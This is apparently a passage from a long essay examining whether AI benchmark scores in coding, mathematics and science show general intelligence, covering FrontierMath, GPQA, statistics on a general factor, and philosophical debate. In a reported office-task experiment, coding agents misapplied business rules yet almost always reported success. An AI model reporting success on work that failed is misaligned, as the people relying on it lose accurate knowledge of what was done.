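| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician, a system of several AI agents | 48% |
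| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% or 90.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The rise is real, but the test conditions also changed. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) set no limit on how much text its system could generate, whereas Epoch AI normally stops a model after a million tokens (short pieces of text). In June 2026 Epoch AI also corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Two of those are public and do not normally count, so each of the other 41 is worth 2.4 percentage points. Astra's 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41, and the two figures for Fable 5 differ by one problem.

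Repeated attempts can raise scores in mathematics too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs. It solved eight in at least one of the runs, which gives a pass@2 of 17%.

Little is known about how well people would do on FrontierMath. Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and that the hardest take days. In a 2025 competition, teams of mathematics students and specialists had four and a half hours to work on a small selection of problems from the first three tiers, and solved an average of about 19%. This baseline is for teams working under time pressure, with many members outside their own fields. Tier 4 has no comparable human score.

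### What a correct final answer shows about reasoning

A 20-digit number is too long to guess by luck, so a model that gets one right without having seen the answer before must have found a method that works for that problem. But it may not have proved the answer. For example, suppose someone marks points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line, and counts the largest possible number of regions inside. For one to five points, the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A solver who assumes that the number always doubles would get full marks on these five questions without understanding the problem, but would answer 32 for six points, when the correct answer is 31.

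Similarly, when FrontierMath's Tier 4 opened, AI systems had solved three of its problems, but their solutions relied on correct assumptions that the systems had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem that AI solved, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts. Astra's solution was fairly close to Pantone's own. The scoring program would have given a point for either approach, so Pantone had to read the work to tell them apart.

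*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* argues that even very hard final-answer tests may not measure reasoning, because a model could also reach the right answer through memory, pattern-matching or shortcuts. This is a fair objection to treating a score as a measure of proof-writing, but a weaker reason to dismiss the score itself, since mathematicians also guess from patterns and a method that gives correct answers to hard problems is useful. Final-answer marking can also underrate a model, because a sound argument with one arithmetic slip scores zero.

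A test can assess the reasoning directly by requiring a proof that a computer can check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes the definitions, the statement and every step of the proof as code. If the code correctly represents the problem and Lean accepts it, the theorem is true. An author can write "sorry" in place of a step they have not yet proved, so a checker has to reject any submission that depends on a "sorry".

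Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses this approach. It has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has 72 hours and a budget of $300 to prove or disprove each one. A separate program checks that the proof is valid, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that it proves the original statement rather than an easier one. Each conjecture must also be translated correctly into Lean, so the mathematician Thomas Bloom reviewed the translations that Epoch AI made itself.

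*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Astra scored 3%, solving two of 68 conjectures. Given this result, Yang-Hui He's conclusion from Tier 4 that AI can solve about 90% of well-defined research problems seems too broad. The people who wrote the Tier 4 problems knew the answers and had chosen questions that they could reduce to one checkable result. The Erdős set is also unrepresentative, because Bloom selected especially difficult problems. It may not stay difficult for long, since people and AI systems had solved 17 of the conjectures by 29 October.

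### Science questions and the effect of guessing

MMLU (2020) has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Its science subjects include biology, chemistry and physics at high-school and college level, as well as astronomy, anatomy and medicine. In a typical school-level question, the activity of a radioactive sample might fall from 800 to 100 counts per minute in 30 days, and the test-taker would choose its half-life from 5, 10, 15 and 20 days. The activity has halved three times, so the answer is 10 days. Developers usually report one average for all 57 subjects, so the score combines science with law, history and philosophy.

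GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, and leading models now score above 90%. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced the test, estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, based partly on strong candidates' results in real exams, but no group of experts took the whole test.

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing will get about 25% right. If a person knows a proportion p of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, the expected score is s = p + (1 − p)/4, so p = (s − 0.25)/0.75. A score of 34.5% corresponds to knowing only about 13% of the answers, while 96% corresponds to about 95%, so the correction matters mainly for low scores. The formula is approximate, because someone who can rule out two options will guess better than chance.

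GPQA (2023) is a much harder set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, meant to be impossible to answer by searching the web. An expert wrote each question, and other experts in the same field tried to answer it and suggested improvements. Highly skilled people from other fields then tried to answer it with unrestricted web access, spending more than 30 minutes per question on average.

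*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the non-experts scored 34%, equivalent to knowing about 12% of the answers and guessing the rest, while experts who held or were studying for a doctorate in the field scored 65%. The experts' score rose to 74% after the creators discounted questions on which the experts later identified clear mistakes of their own. The 31-point gap is good evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge that is hard to acquire in half an hour.

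GPQA Diamond, the version that developers usually report, keeps 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Choosing questions that experts got right removes many doubtful ones, but it also means that the experts' 65% is not a baseline for Diamond. In 2024 OpenAI recruited a new group of experts with doctorates, who scored about 70%. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA appeared in November 2023, and Astra scored 96.0% in September 2026.

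Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 questions from specialists in over a hundred subjects. Mathematics is the largest subject, and many questions are in the natural sciences. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice and the rest have short answers, so guessing helps much less than on GPQA. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models of the time had failed, which partly explains why those models scored below 10% in January 2025. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra 57.2%, both with tools. No one has measured a human baseline for the full exam, and any one person would probably do badly outside a few subjects.

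### Which tests still separate the best systems

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats benchmark scores above 90% as too high to distinguish between models. The table uses this threshold and the spread of recent scores.

| Test | Size | Human baseline | First or early AI score | Later score | Separates the best systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | None | 28.8% (July 2021) | Above 90% (2024) | No, saturated |
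| APPS | 5,000 test problems | None | About 1% (2021) | Developers rarely report it | Unclear |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | None | 33.2% (August 2024) | About 81% (February 2026) | Poorly, because of faulty and leaked tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Version 2.0 had 89 | None | 57.9% (September 2026) | Same | Yes |
| GSM8K | About 8,500 | None | About 55% (2021) | Above 95% (2024) | No, saturated |
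| MATH | 12,500 | 40% to 90%, from a few students | 6.9% (2021) | 94.8% on a subset (September 2024) | No, saturated |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 295 | About 19% for teams, on a small selection | Under 2% (November 2024) | 24.8% (September 2025) | Probably not, since models have saturated Tier 4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 | None | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | No, saturated |
| MMLU | Nearly 16,000 | 34.5% for online workers, about 89.8% estimated for experts | 43.9% (2020) | Above 90% | No, saturated |
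| GPQA Diamond | 198 | About 70% for experts | 39% (November 2023) | 96.0% (September 2026) | No, saturated |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | None | Below 10% (January 2025) | 65.0% with tools (September 2026) | Yes |

The six models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a difference of about seven questions. Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash was between one and two questions, which could easily be chance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same models scored between 19.1% and 57.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored lowest. Judged on GPQA alone, Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would seem almost equally capable.

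It is hard to predict the score at which a test will stop being useful. Krakauer fitted a curve to GPQA Diamond scores up to December 2025, and it levelled off at 92%. Nine months later, all six models in OpenAI's comparison had scored above that. The equivalent curve for HumanEval levelled off at 104%, an impossible score. A test can also be too hard to separate systems. When the best model solves only two of the 68 Erdős conjectures, the other models' scores are too close together to rank them well.

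Evaluators have responded by changing their batteries. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis lists the nine tests in its index in November 2026. They include Terminal-Bench 4.0, a version of it for scientific research, and a selection from Humanity's Last Exam called HLE-Diamond, but not HumanEval, MMLU or GPQA. The same model does not always lead on these newer tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on HLE-Diamond, while GPT-6.2 Astra led on the scientific version of Terminal-Bench.

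## Why would success in all three domains be evidence of general intelligence?

Anyone who concludes that a system has general intelligence because it does well at coding, mathematics and science has to explain why success in those three areas would be evidence of ability in others.

### Tasks outside a model's training

One explanation is breadth. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a March 2023 study of an early version of GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, claimed that the model had a form of general intelligence. Krakauer summarises the evidence as GPT-4's ability to solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. In one test, the model had to prove in verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line rhyming. The proof is in many textbooks, but hardly anyone writes it as a poem, so the model had to combine two skills that rarely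 appear together in its training text.

Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, used the same idea to separate general systems from narrow ones. On their account, a narrow system does only the task, or fixed list of tasks, that its developers trained it on. A longer list doesn't make the system general, because engineers still chose everything on it. A general system can also do tasks that its designers never thought of. Language models could already translate between some pairs of languages without having seen example translations between them. They could also learn a new task from a description in the prompt. For instance, if a user defined "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and asked for some, a model could correctly answer "warm" and "cold" without having seen the word before.

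A program trained to predict the next word of a text can become surprisingly versatile. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that this task is special because doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak and still play chess or do mathematics, but Agüera y Arcas says that language models do not cleanly separate language from reasoning.

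In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) disputed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim, comparing it with Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that researchers could solve computer vision in a summer. Minsky's example is a good reason to distrust predictions, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing what existing models could do. Goertzel made a more specific complaint to Musser, that GPT-6 Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. But a system that could do everything one experienced researcher can do would easily count as general under most definitions of AGI.

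François Chollet's 2019 objection is harder to answer. He argued that a developer can use enough training data to make a system skilled at a benchmark without giving it any general ability to reason. One reply is to test systems on tasks outside their training, since developers can't prepare a system for tasks they haven't foreseen. This reply works less well for coding, mathematics and science, because developers do prepare their systems for these. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) describes how developers train recent reasoning models on large numbers of problems whose answers a computer can check. By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's own standard, a model that has practised all three subjects may just have a longer list of trained tasks. Its scores support the breadth argument only to the extent that the test problems differ in kind from those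 it practised.

### The evidence people accept about each other

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a different argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues apply this standard to language models and conclude that current models have general intelligence if individual people do.

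Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson, who described their argument for their university. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. They cite a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at mathematical olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. Chen and colleagues argue that the best models have reached both tiers. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, and they don't think general intelligence depends on it, since hardly any humans have made one. They also don't think a system has to be free of errors or good at everything, because no person is.

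The argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the observations. If a student wins an olympiad medal, passes doctoral exams in two sciences and proposes an experiment that works, a broad ability to reason explains these results more simply than several unrelated tricks would. On this view, success in coding, mathematics and science is evidence of general intelligence because the domains are different enough that a separate trick for each would be a strained explanation.

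A test score that is good evidence of general intelligence in a person can be poor evidence of it in a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, yet nobody thinks that this alone makes them AGIs. In people, skill at IQ-style puzzles may go with a wider set of abilities, but the same need not be true of an AI system, which may combine superhuman ability in one area with surprising failures in another. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who believe that AGI is here, make a similar point about exams. When a person passes a law exam, they write, we assume competence at a range of related tasks. But developers often tune a model narrowly to the types of question in the exam, and models that could pass legal and medical exams in 2023 were not qualified to practise.

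Chen and colleagues also say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for language models. That is true, but we already know a lot about people before they take any test. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this point in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, he writes, but would have to look harder if they knew that many people were making convincing imitations. Similarly, when we judge what a system's answers show, it is relevant that engineers built it to produce humanlike ones.

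Maudlin's second objection is that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could in principle pass any typed test without being at all intelligent. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, possible strings of 50 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that such a table would be impossibly large but says this doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that behaviour is not what intelligence consists of. The example does show that, but an evaluator wants to know the most likely explanation of an actual model's behaviour, and no actual model is a complete look-up table. The realistic worry is that a model has memorised some of the test.

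### Does it matter how the answers are produced?

Several replies to Chen and colleagues concern how language models work. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that claims of AGI confuse intelligence with an increasingly good statistical approximation of it, and that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs containing people from those without. The pigeons could do this with pictures they had never seen, but nobody concludes that they could reason abstractly.

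The pigeons had still learned something real, and an experimenter could give them other tasks to find out how little else they had learned. The example is a good argument against drawing conclusions from one kind of test, but a weaker argument against drawing them from a varied battery.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources and often reached the same final classifications. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, however, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give a confident answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this to show that similar outputs conceal different processes. But they found the difference by comparing how people and models behave under uncertainty. A battery could test for that too, but coding and mathematics tests with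 one correct answer per question mostly don't.

Describing models as statistical approximators doesn't settle much by itself. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that, in theory, a neural network can approximate any computable function as closely as one likes, so it might approximate whatever procedure a person follows to solve a problem. Some critics say more precisely that models interpolate between examples in their training data and can't go beyond them. The *Leiter Reports* commenter replies that this distinction is hard to apply outside toy examples. A language model's inputs can vary in so many ways at once that almost any new input lies outside the range of the training examples, and nobody can specify exactly what that range is.

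Mathematical discoveries are a better test of the objection. In early 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that AI had proved Erdős problems mainly by quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Obscurity can't explain the proposed Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI disclosed in September, since many mathematicians had tried to solve that problem. The solution may still recombine known techniques, but so does much human mathematics. It is much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than the Erdős proofs, though it provides little evidence of abilities outside mathematics.

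In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as comparable black boxes. Vannacci argues that intelligence is the best explanation scientists have for what people do, because they don't fully understand how the human mind works. They do know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict the next token by statistical optimisation. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour without adding intelligence. A longer Italian article by Vannacci responds to the objection that models are too complicated for anyone to follow. It accepts that tracing a particular output step by step may be very difficult, but argues that a system with a known architecture and objective is complex rather than mysterious.

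However, we can know what developers trained a system to do without knowing how it does it. A chess program's objective is to win, but it could pursue that by searching through future positions or by recalling old games. Likewise, a model that predicts the next token could have memorised a proof or worked it out. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, said that researchers had built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. The letter's description is also incomplete, because developers now train models further by rewarding correct solutions. And if a known mechanism ruled out intelligence, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from human beings, so they qualify whatever their mechanism is. But that answer distinguishes people from machines by how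 the word got its meaning, so it no longer matters that only one of them is a black box.

The philosopher Edward Feser charges that the argument begs the question, or assumes what it is supposed to prove. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, identifies an assumption that would make it do so, namely functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than by what it is made of. Functionalists already accept that the right behaviour, produced by a system organised in the right way, is enough for intelligence. People who think intelligence requires a kind of understanding that no pattern of behaviour guarantees will reject that premise, however many tests the system passes.

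How much this matters depends on the conclusion. Behavioural evidence is the right kind for the claim that a system is an AGI in Morris and colleagues' sense, which concerns only what the system can do. The charge is fair against the stronger conclusion that language models understand things or have minds. Chen and colleagues invite the charge by switching between "AGI" and "human-level intelligence". They also define general intelligence by what humans can do but later dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans, even though, as Daniel Story writes in another comment on *Daily Nous*, controlling one's movements is one of the things humans can do.

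### The open-endedness of programming

Coding may seem to need less support from the other two domains as evidence of general intelligence, because a programmer can write any computable procedure as a program. Many tasks outside computing can therefore become programming tasks. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) describes a hypothetical program that could prove or disprove any statement. A system able to write that program would be doing mathematics. The survey expected results of that magnitude to take several decades. Eight years later, AI systems were settling open conjectures, but one at a time and without such an all-purpose program.

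The argument also has a practical version. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes code as a universal medium in which an AI agent can both reason and act. The agent can write a script to analyse data, operate a website or play a game, and use error messages to find what to fix. Most office work already happens in software. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) cite, as support for this argument, a finding that adding code to a model's training data improved its results on reasoning tests in ordinary language by up to 8.2%. They also cite evidence that agents acting by running Python had a success rate 20% higher on tasks outside coding than agents that used other formats.

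Being able to express any procedure in a language doesn't mean knowing which procedure to express. Every laptop is universal in Turing's sense, since it can run any program that fits in its memory, but someone still has to supply the program. *Program Synthesis is Σ₃⁰-Complete* (2024) proves that the general problem of finding a program to meet a specification is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. "Σ₃⁰-complete" means as hard as any problem of the form "there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z*", followed by a condition that a computer can check. The halting problem needs only one "there is", for the number of steps after which the program stops, and even that problem can't be solved by any algorithm in every case. So "can program anything" can't be literally true of any computer system. As far as anyone knows, people face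 the same limit, so it doesn't make AI less general than humans.

Ivanov and colleagues' experiment shows where the practical argument fails. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete office tasks by writing and running code, with little documentation. One task was to supply two customers with chairs before their deadlines and within their budgets, while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%. The evaluators compared the company's database with the correct result.

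On ten easy tasks, such as creating an invoice or choosing the cheapest supplier, the Claude agent reliably scored above 80%. Both agents began to fail as the number of decisions and constraints grew to five or more, often in ways that had little to do with programming. An agent told to order only from American suppliers ignored the country recorded in the database and chose companies with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names. Another task was to throw away circuit boards with water damage. The agent assumed they were in a fridge, found no fridge, and concluded that someone had already thrown them away. In both cases the code ran correctly, and the agents almost always reported success. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that this is because a coding mistake usually produces an error message, whereas a program that breaks a company's rules may run without one.

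Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, the experiment separates skill at coding from the knowledge and judgment needed to decide what the code should do. HumanEval and similar tests mainly measure coding skill, because their problems include the specification. Programming is open-ended, which is a good reason to expect a strong coder to be useful in many fields, but each field still needs its own test.

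### How much should three passes count?

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to quantify this inference. Suppose the evaluator thinks a system has a 10% chance of being general and a 90% chance of being specialised. Suppose also that a general system would pass each test 90% of the time and a specialised one 30% of the time, so a pass is three times as likely if the system is general. The evaluator starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the system is general and multiplies them by three for each independent pass.

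| Tests passed | Odds that the system is general | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Coding | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Coding and mathematics | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Coding, mathematics and science | 27 to 9 | 75% |

"Independent" here means that, among specialised systems, those that pass the coding test are no more likely than the others to pass in mathematics or science. If all three tests instead measure the same thing, such as skill at problems with one checkable answer, then any system that passes one will pass them all, whether it is specialised or general. The second and third passes then add no information, and the probability stays at 25%.

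Real tests are probably somewhere in between. For example, a specialised system might pass the coding test 30% of the time, the mathematics test 60% of the time once it has passed coding, and the science test 90% of the time once it has passed both. If a general system still passes each test 90% of the time, the three passes multiply the odds that a system is general by 3, 1.5 and 1. The final probability is 33%, and the science test adds no evidence. Correlations between models' scores can help evaluators estimate how much the tests overlap, but they aren't enough to determine this probability, because it depends on how specialised systems in particular would do.

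In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, independent lines of investigation confirm a hypothesis more than repetitions of similar studies do (Osimani and Landes, *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*). On this principle, an evaluator should learn more from a coding test and a science test than from two coding tests. But the thesis has exceptions. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) models positive results from instruments that might be unreliable, and Claveau and Grenier report that variety did not always increase confirmation in Bovens and Hartmann's published results. One reason is that repeated positive results from the same instrument can increase confidence that the instrument works. An evaluator who doubts whether a test measures anything useful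 may therefore learn more by repeating it than by adding another doubtful test from a new subject.

The starting probability matters as much as the tests. If it is 1% instead of 10%, three independent passes raise the probability to only 21%. For an adult human it might start at 99%, and the same passes would hardly change it. We credit people with general intelligence on weak evidence because we are already nearly sure they have it. Different starting probabilities help explain why Chen and colleagues and their critics can disagree about the same results.

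Failing a test lowers the probability that a system is general. With the original pass rates, a general system fails a test 10% of the time and a specialised one 70% of the time, so a failure divides the odds of generality by seven. If a system passed coding and mathematics but failed science, the probability that it is general would drop from 50% to 12.5%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that this is too harsh, because even a very capable AI may fail tasks that people find easy. If a general system instead passes only 60% of the time and a specialised one 20%, a pass is still three times as likely from a general system, but a failure only halves the odds, and the probability after the failed science test is 33%.

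## Do coding, mathematics and science abilities go together in AI models?

Language models that do well at mathematics usually do well at coding and science too. This correlation is strong, and psychologists have studied a similar one in people for more than a century. Researchers know much less about why it occurs in AI models, or whether improving a model's mathematics also improves its coding.

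### The positive manifold

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even quite different ones. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Psychologists say a battery of tests shows a positive manifold if every pair of tests in it has a positive correlation.

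Ilić and Gignac (2024) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that people's scores on different tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. This pattern of positive correlations, called a positive manifold, also appears in dogs, orangutans and deer. Researchers look for one in AI by treating each model as an individual test-taker.

Spearman's explanation was a single general ability, which he called *g*. *AI Cartography* (2026) gives a version of this idea for AI benchmarks. In simplified form, a model's score on a test is

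score = λ × *g* + ε,

where *g* is the model's general ability and λ, the test's "loading", is how strongly the test depends on that ability. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as luck and skills that only this test needs. At the opposite extreme, each benchmark measures a separate ability and all the correlations between benchmarks are zero. Real scores fall somewhere in between, so researchers need a way to measure how close they come to the single-ability picture.

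### How researchers extract a general factor

One common method is principal component analysis. The researcher rescales the scores on each test to have a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, which is called the first principal component. Researchers call this component a general factor if it accounts for most of the variance in the battery and every test has a positive weight.

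Suppose a battery has one test each for coding, mathematics and science, and every pair of tests correlates at *r*. The correlations form a three-by-three table with 1s on the diagonal and *r* everywhere else. Each row adds up to 1 + 2*r*, so multiplying the table by the equal weights (1, 1, 1) gives the same weights back, multiplied by 1 + 2*r*. That number is the first eigenvalue of the table (for positive *r*), and it equals the variance that the first component explains. The three tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component's share is

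(1 + 2*r*)/3.

This comes to 87% at *r* = 0.8 and 60% at *r* = 0.4. The other two components cover the remaining differences, such as a model being better at coding than expected from its mathematics ability.

Even if the three tests were uncorrelated, the formula would give 33%. With *K* tests it becomes (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*, which can't fall below 1/*K* unless *r* is negative. A general factor that explains 60% of the variance is therefore more impressive in a large battery, because it requires a higher average correlation, about 0.59 with thirty tests compared with 0.4 with three.

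Factor analysis, a related method, is meant to count only the variance that the tests share. In the three-test example, the general factor's share would equal *r*, which is 80% where principal component analysis gives 87%, and 40% where principal component analysis gives 60%. Studies that use different methods can therefore report quite different percentages for the same correlations.

These percentages don't measure how capable any system is. If three weak models scored 10, 20 and 30 on every test, and three strong ones scored 70, 80 and 90, the correlations within each group would be perfect and the first component would explain 100% of the variance, even though the weak models would do badly on every test. If every model scored 100 on every test, their scores wouldn't differ, so there would be no general factor to find.

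Some researchers want to define AGI by the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different tests to correlate positively. Ilić and Gignac cite a proposal by Gignac and Szodorai to do this, on the grounds that people show general intelligence at every level of ability. Krakauer likewise argues that claims that a model is approaching AGI should be about correlations between benchmarks. But these correlations are calculated across a group of models, so a single model doesn't have any. They can help an evaluator predict a model's coding score from its mathematics score if the model resembles those in the sample, but not judge whether either score is good enough for AGI.

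### What the studies found

Researchers have looked for a general factor in several collections of benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac analysed the largest sample of models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores that Artificial Analysis had collected, and Krakauer took most scores from developers' own reports. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers the broadest range of tests.

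| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained by the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 65.6% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | Principal components | About half |

All four analyses found one dominant dimension. In people, a general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance, so the models' scores seem to correlate more strongly than people's. An earlier analysis of 29 models, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews, found a lower average correlation of 0.56.

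Ilić and Gignac downloaded their scores in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models, but many were near copies of each other, which could have inflated the correlations. They removed models with very similar scores or names until 591 were left. The larger samples gave much the same results. All the correlations were positive and averaged 0.73.

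Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. Some have thousands of questions, and models don't get tired or distracted, so chance affects their scores less. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was lower, at 0.63. The battery was also narrow, with no tests of spatial ability. In people, too, verbal tests correlate more strongly with each other, at about 0.55 to 0.60, than the tests in a varied battery do.

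This study provides little evidence about coding or science. None of the 12 tests involved programming, and the closest to a science test was a set of questions on health and medical genetics. Nine of the tests came from MMLU, so they shared its multiple-choice format. Subject was a poor predictor of which scores correlated. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two groups of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, while a combined test of algebra, statistics and econometrics correlated at 0.80 with European history.

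Ilić and Gignac call the factor they found "artificial general ability" to avoid deciding whether it is intelligence, which in their view requires success at new tasks, or achievement, which can come from training on similar tasks. Krakauer reports that they settled on achievement, but in their paper they write that it is still unclear which one the factor represents. They do mention Gignac and Szodorai's earlier argument that achievement fits the evidence better.

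Krakauer's battery is closer to those people cite as evidence of AGI. It consists of HumanEval for coding, GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, GPQA Diamond for science, and MMLU. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, but only 19 had results on all five tests. The first component of those 19 models' scores explained 90% of the variance, and the second was no larger than chance could produce.

Much of that 90% comes from progress over time. A model from 2025 will usually beat one from 2023 at everything, so a sample that covers several years will show strong correlations even if the abilities have little to do with each other. Release date alone accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each test over time, then used only each model's distance above or below the line. The correlations were still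 all positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance.

Once Krakauer had removed the trend, the strongest correlation was between HumanEval, a coding test, and GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, at 0.90. MATH, which uses competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a science test, came next at 0.86, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at only 0.47. Each mathematics test therefore correlated more strongly with a test in another subject than with the other mathematics test. Krakauer suggests that GSM8K and HumanEval test whether a model can carry out a procedure, whereas MATH and GPQA Diamond test reasoning. The pattern could also reflect difficulty, since GSM8K and HumanEval are easier and the best models reached high scores on them sooner.

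Krakauer also removed the first component from the original scores, and seven of the ten correlations between the leftover scores were negative. He takes this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others, such as knowledge at the expense of code, but removing the component makes negative correlations almost inevitable. The first component weights the five tests nearly equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five leftover scores then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. Five sets of numbers with equal variances that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24, so it is not evidence of a trade-off.

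### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that the link between these abilities is weakening. On a battery without GPQA Diamond, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. The last period included the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer attributes the decline to companies beginning to specialise, after they had all been building larger models in much the same way.

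The figure for the reasoning models is very uncertain. With only four models, the first component explains at least a third of the variance even if the tests have nothing in common, and one unusual model can change the result a lot. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

Saturation could also lower the correlations, since the leading models had little room left to improve on HumanEval and GSM8K by late 2024. When models are only a few points apart, luck and mistakes in the answer key account for more of the differences between them, so the correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely connected as before. These objections apply less to the drop from 92% to 80%, but each figure comes from fewer than ten models.

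The general factor seems to persist in a later sample of 156 models. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor, on which all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76. They see this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

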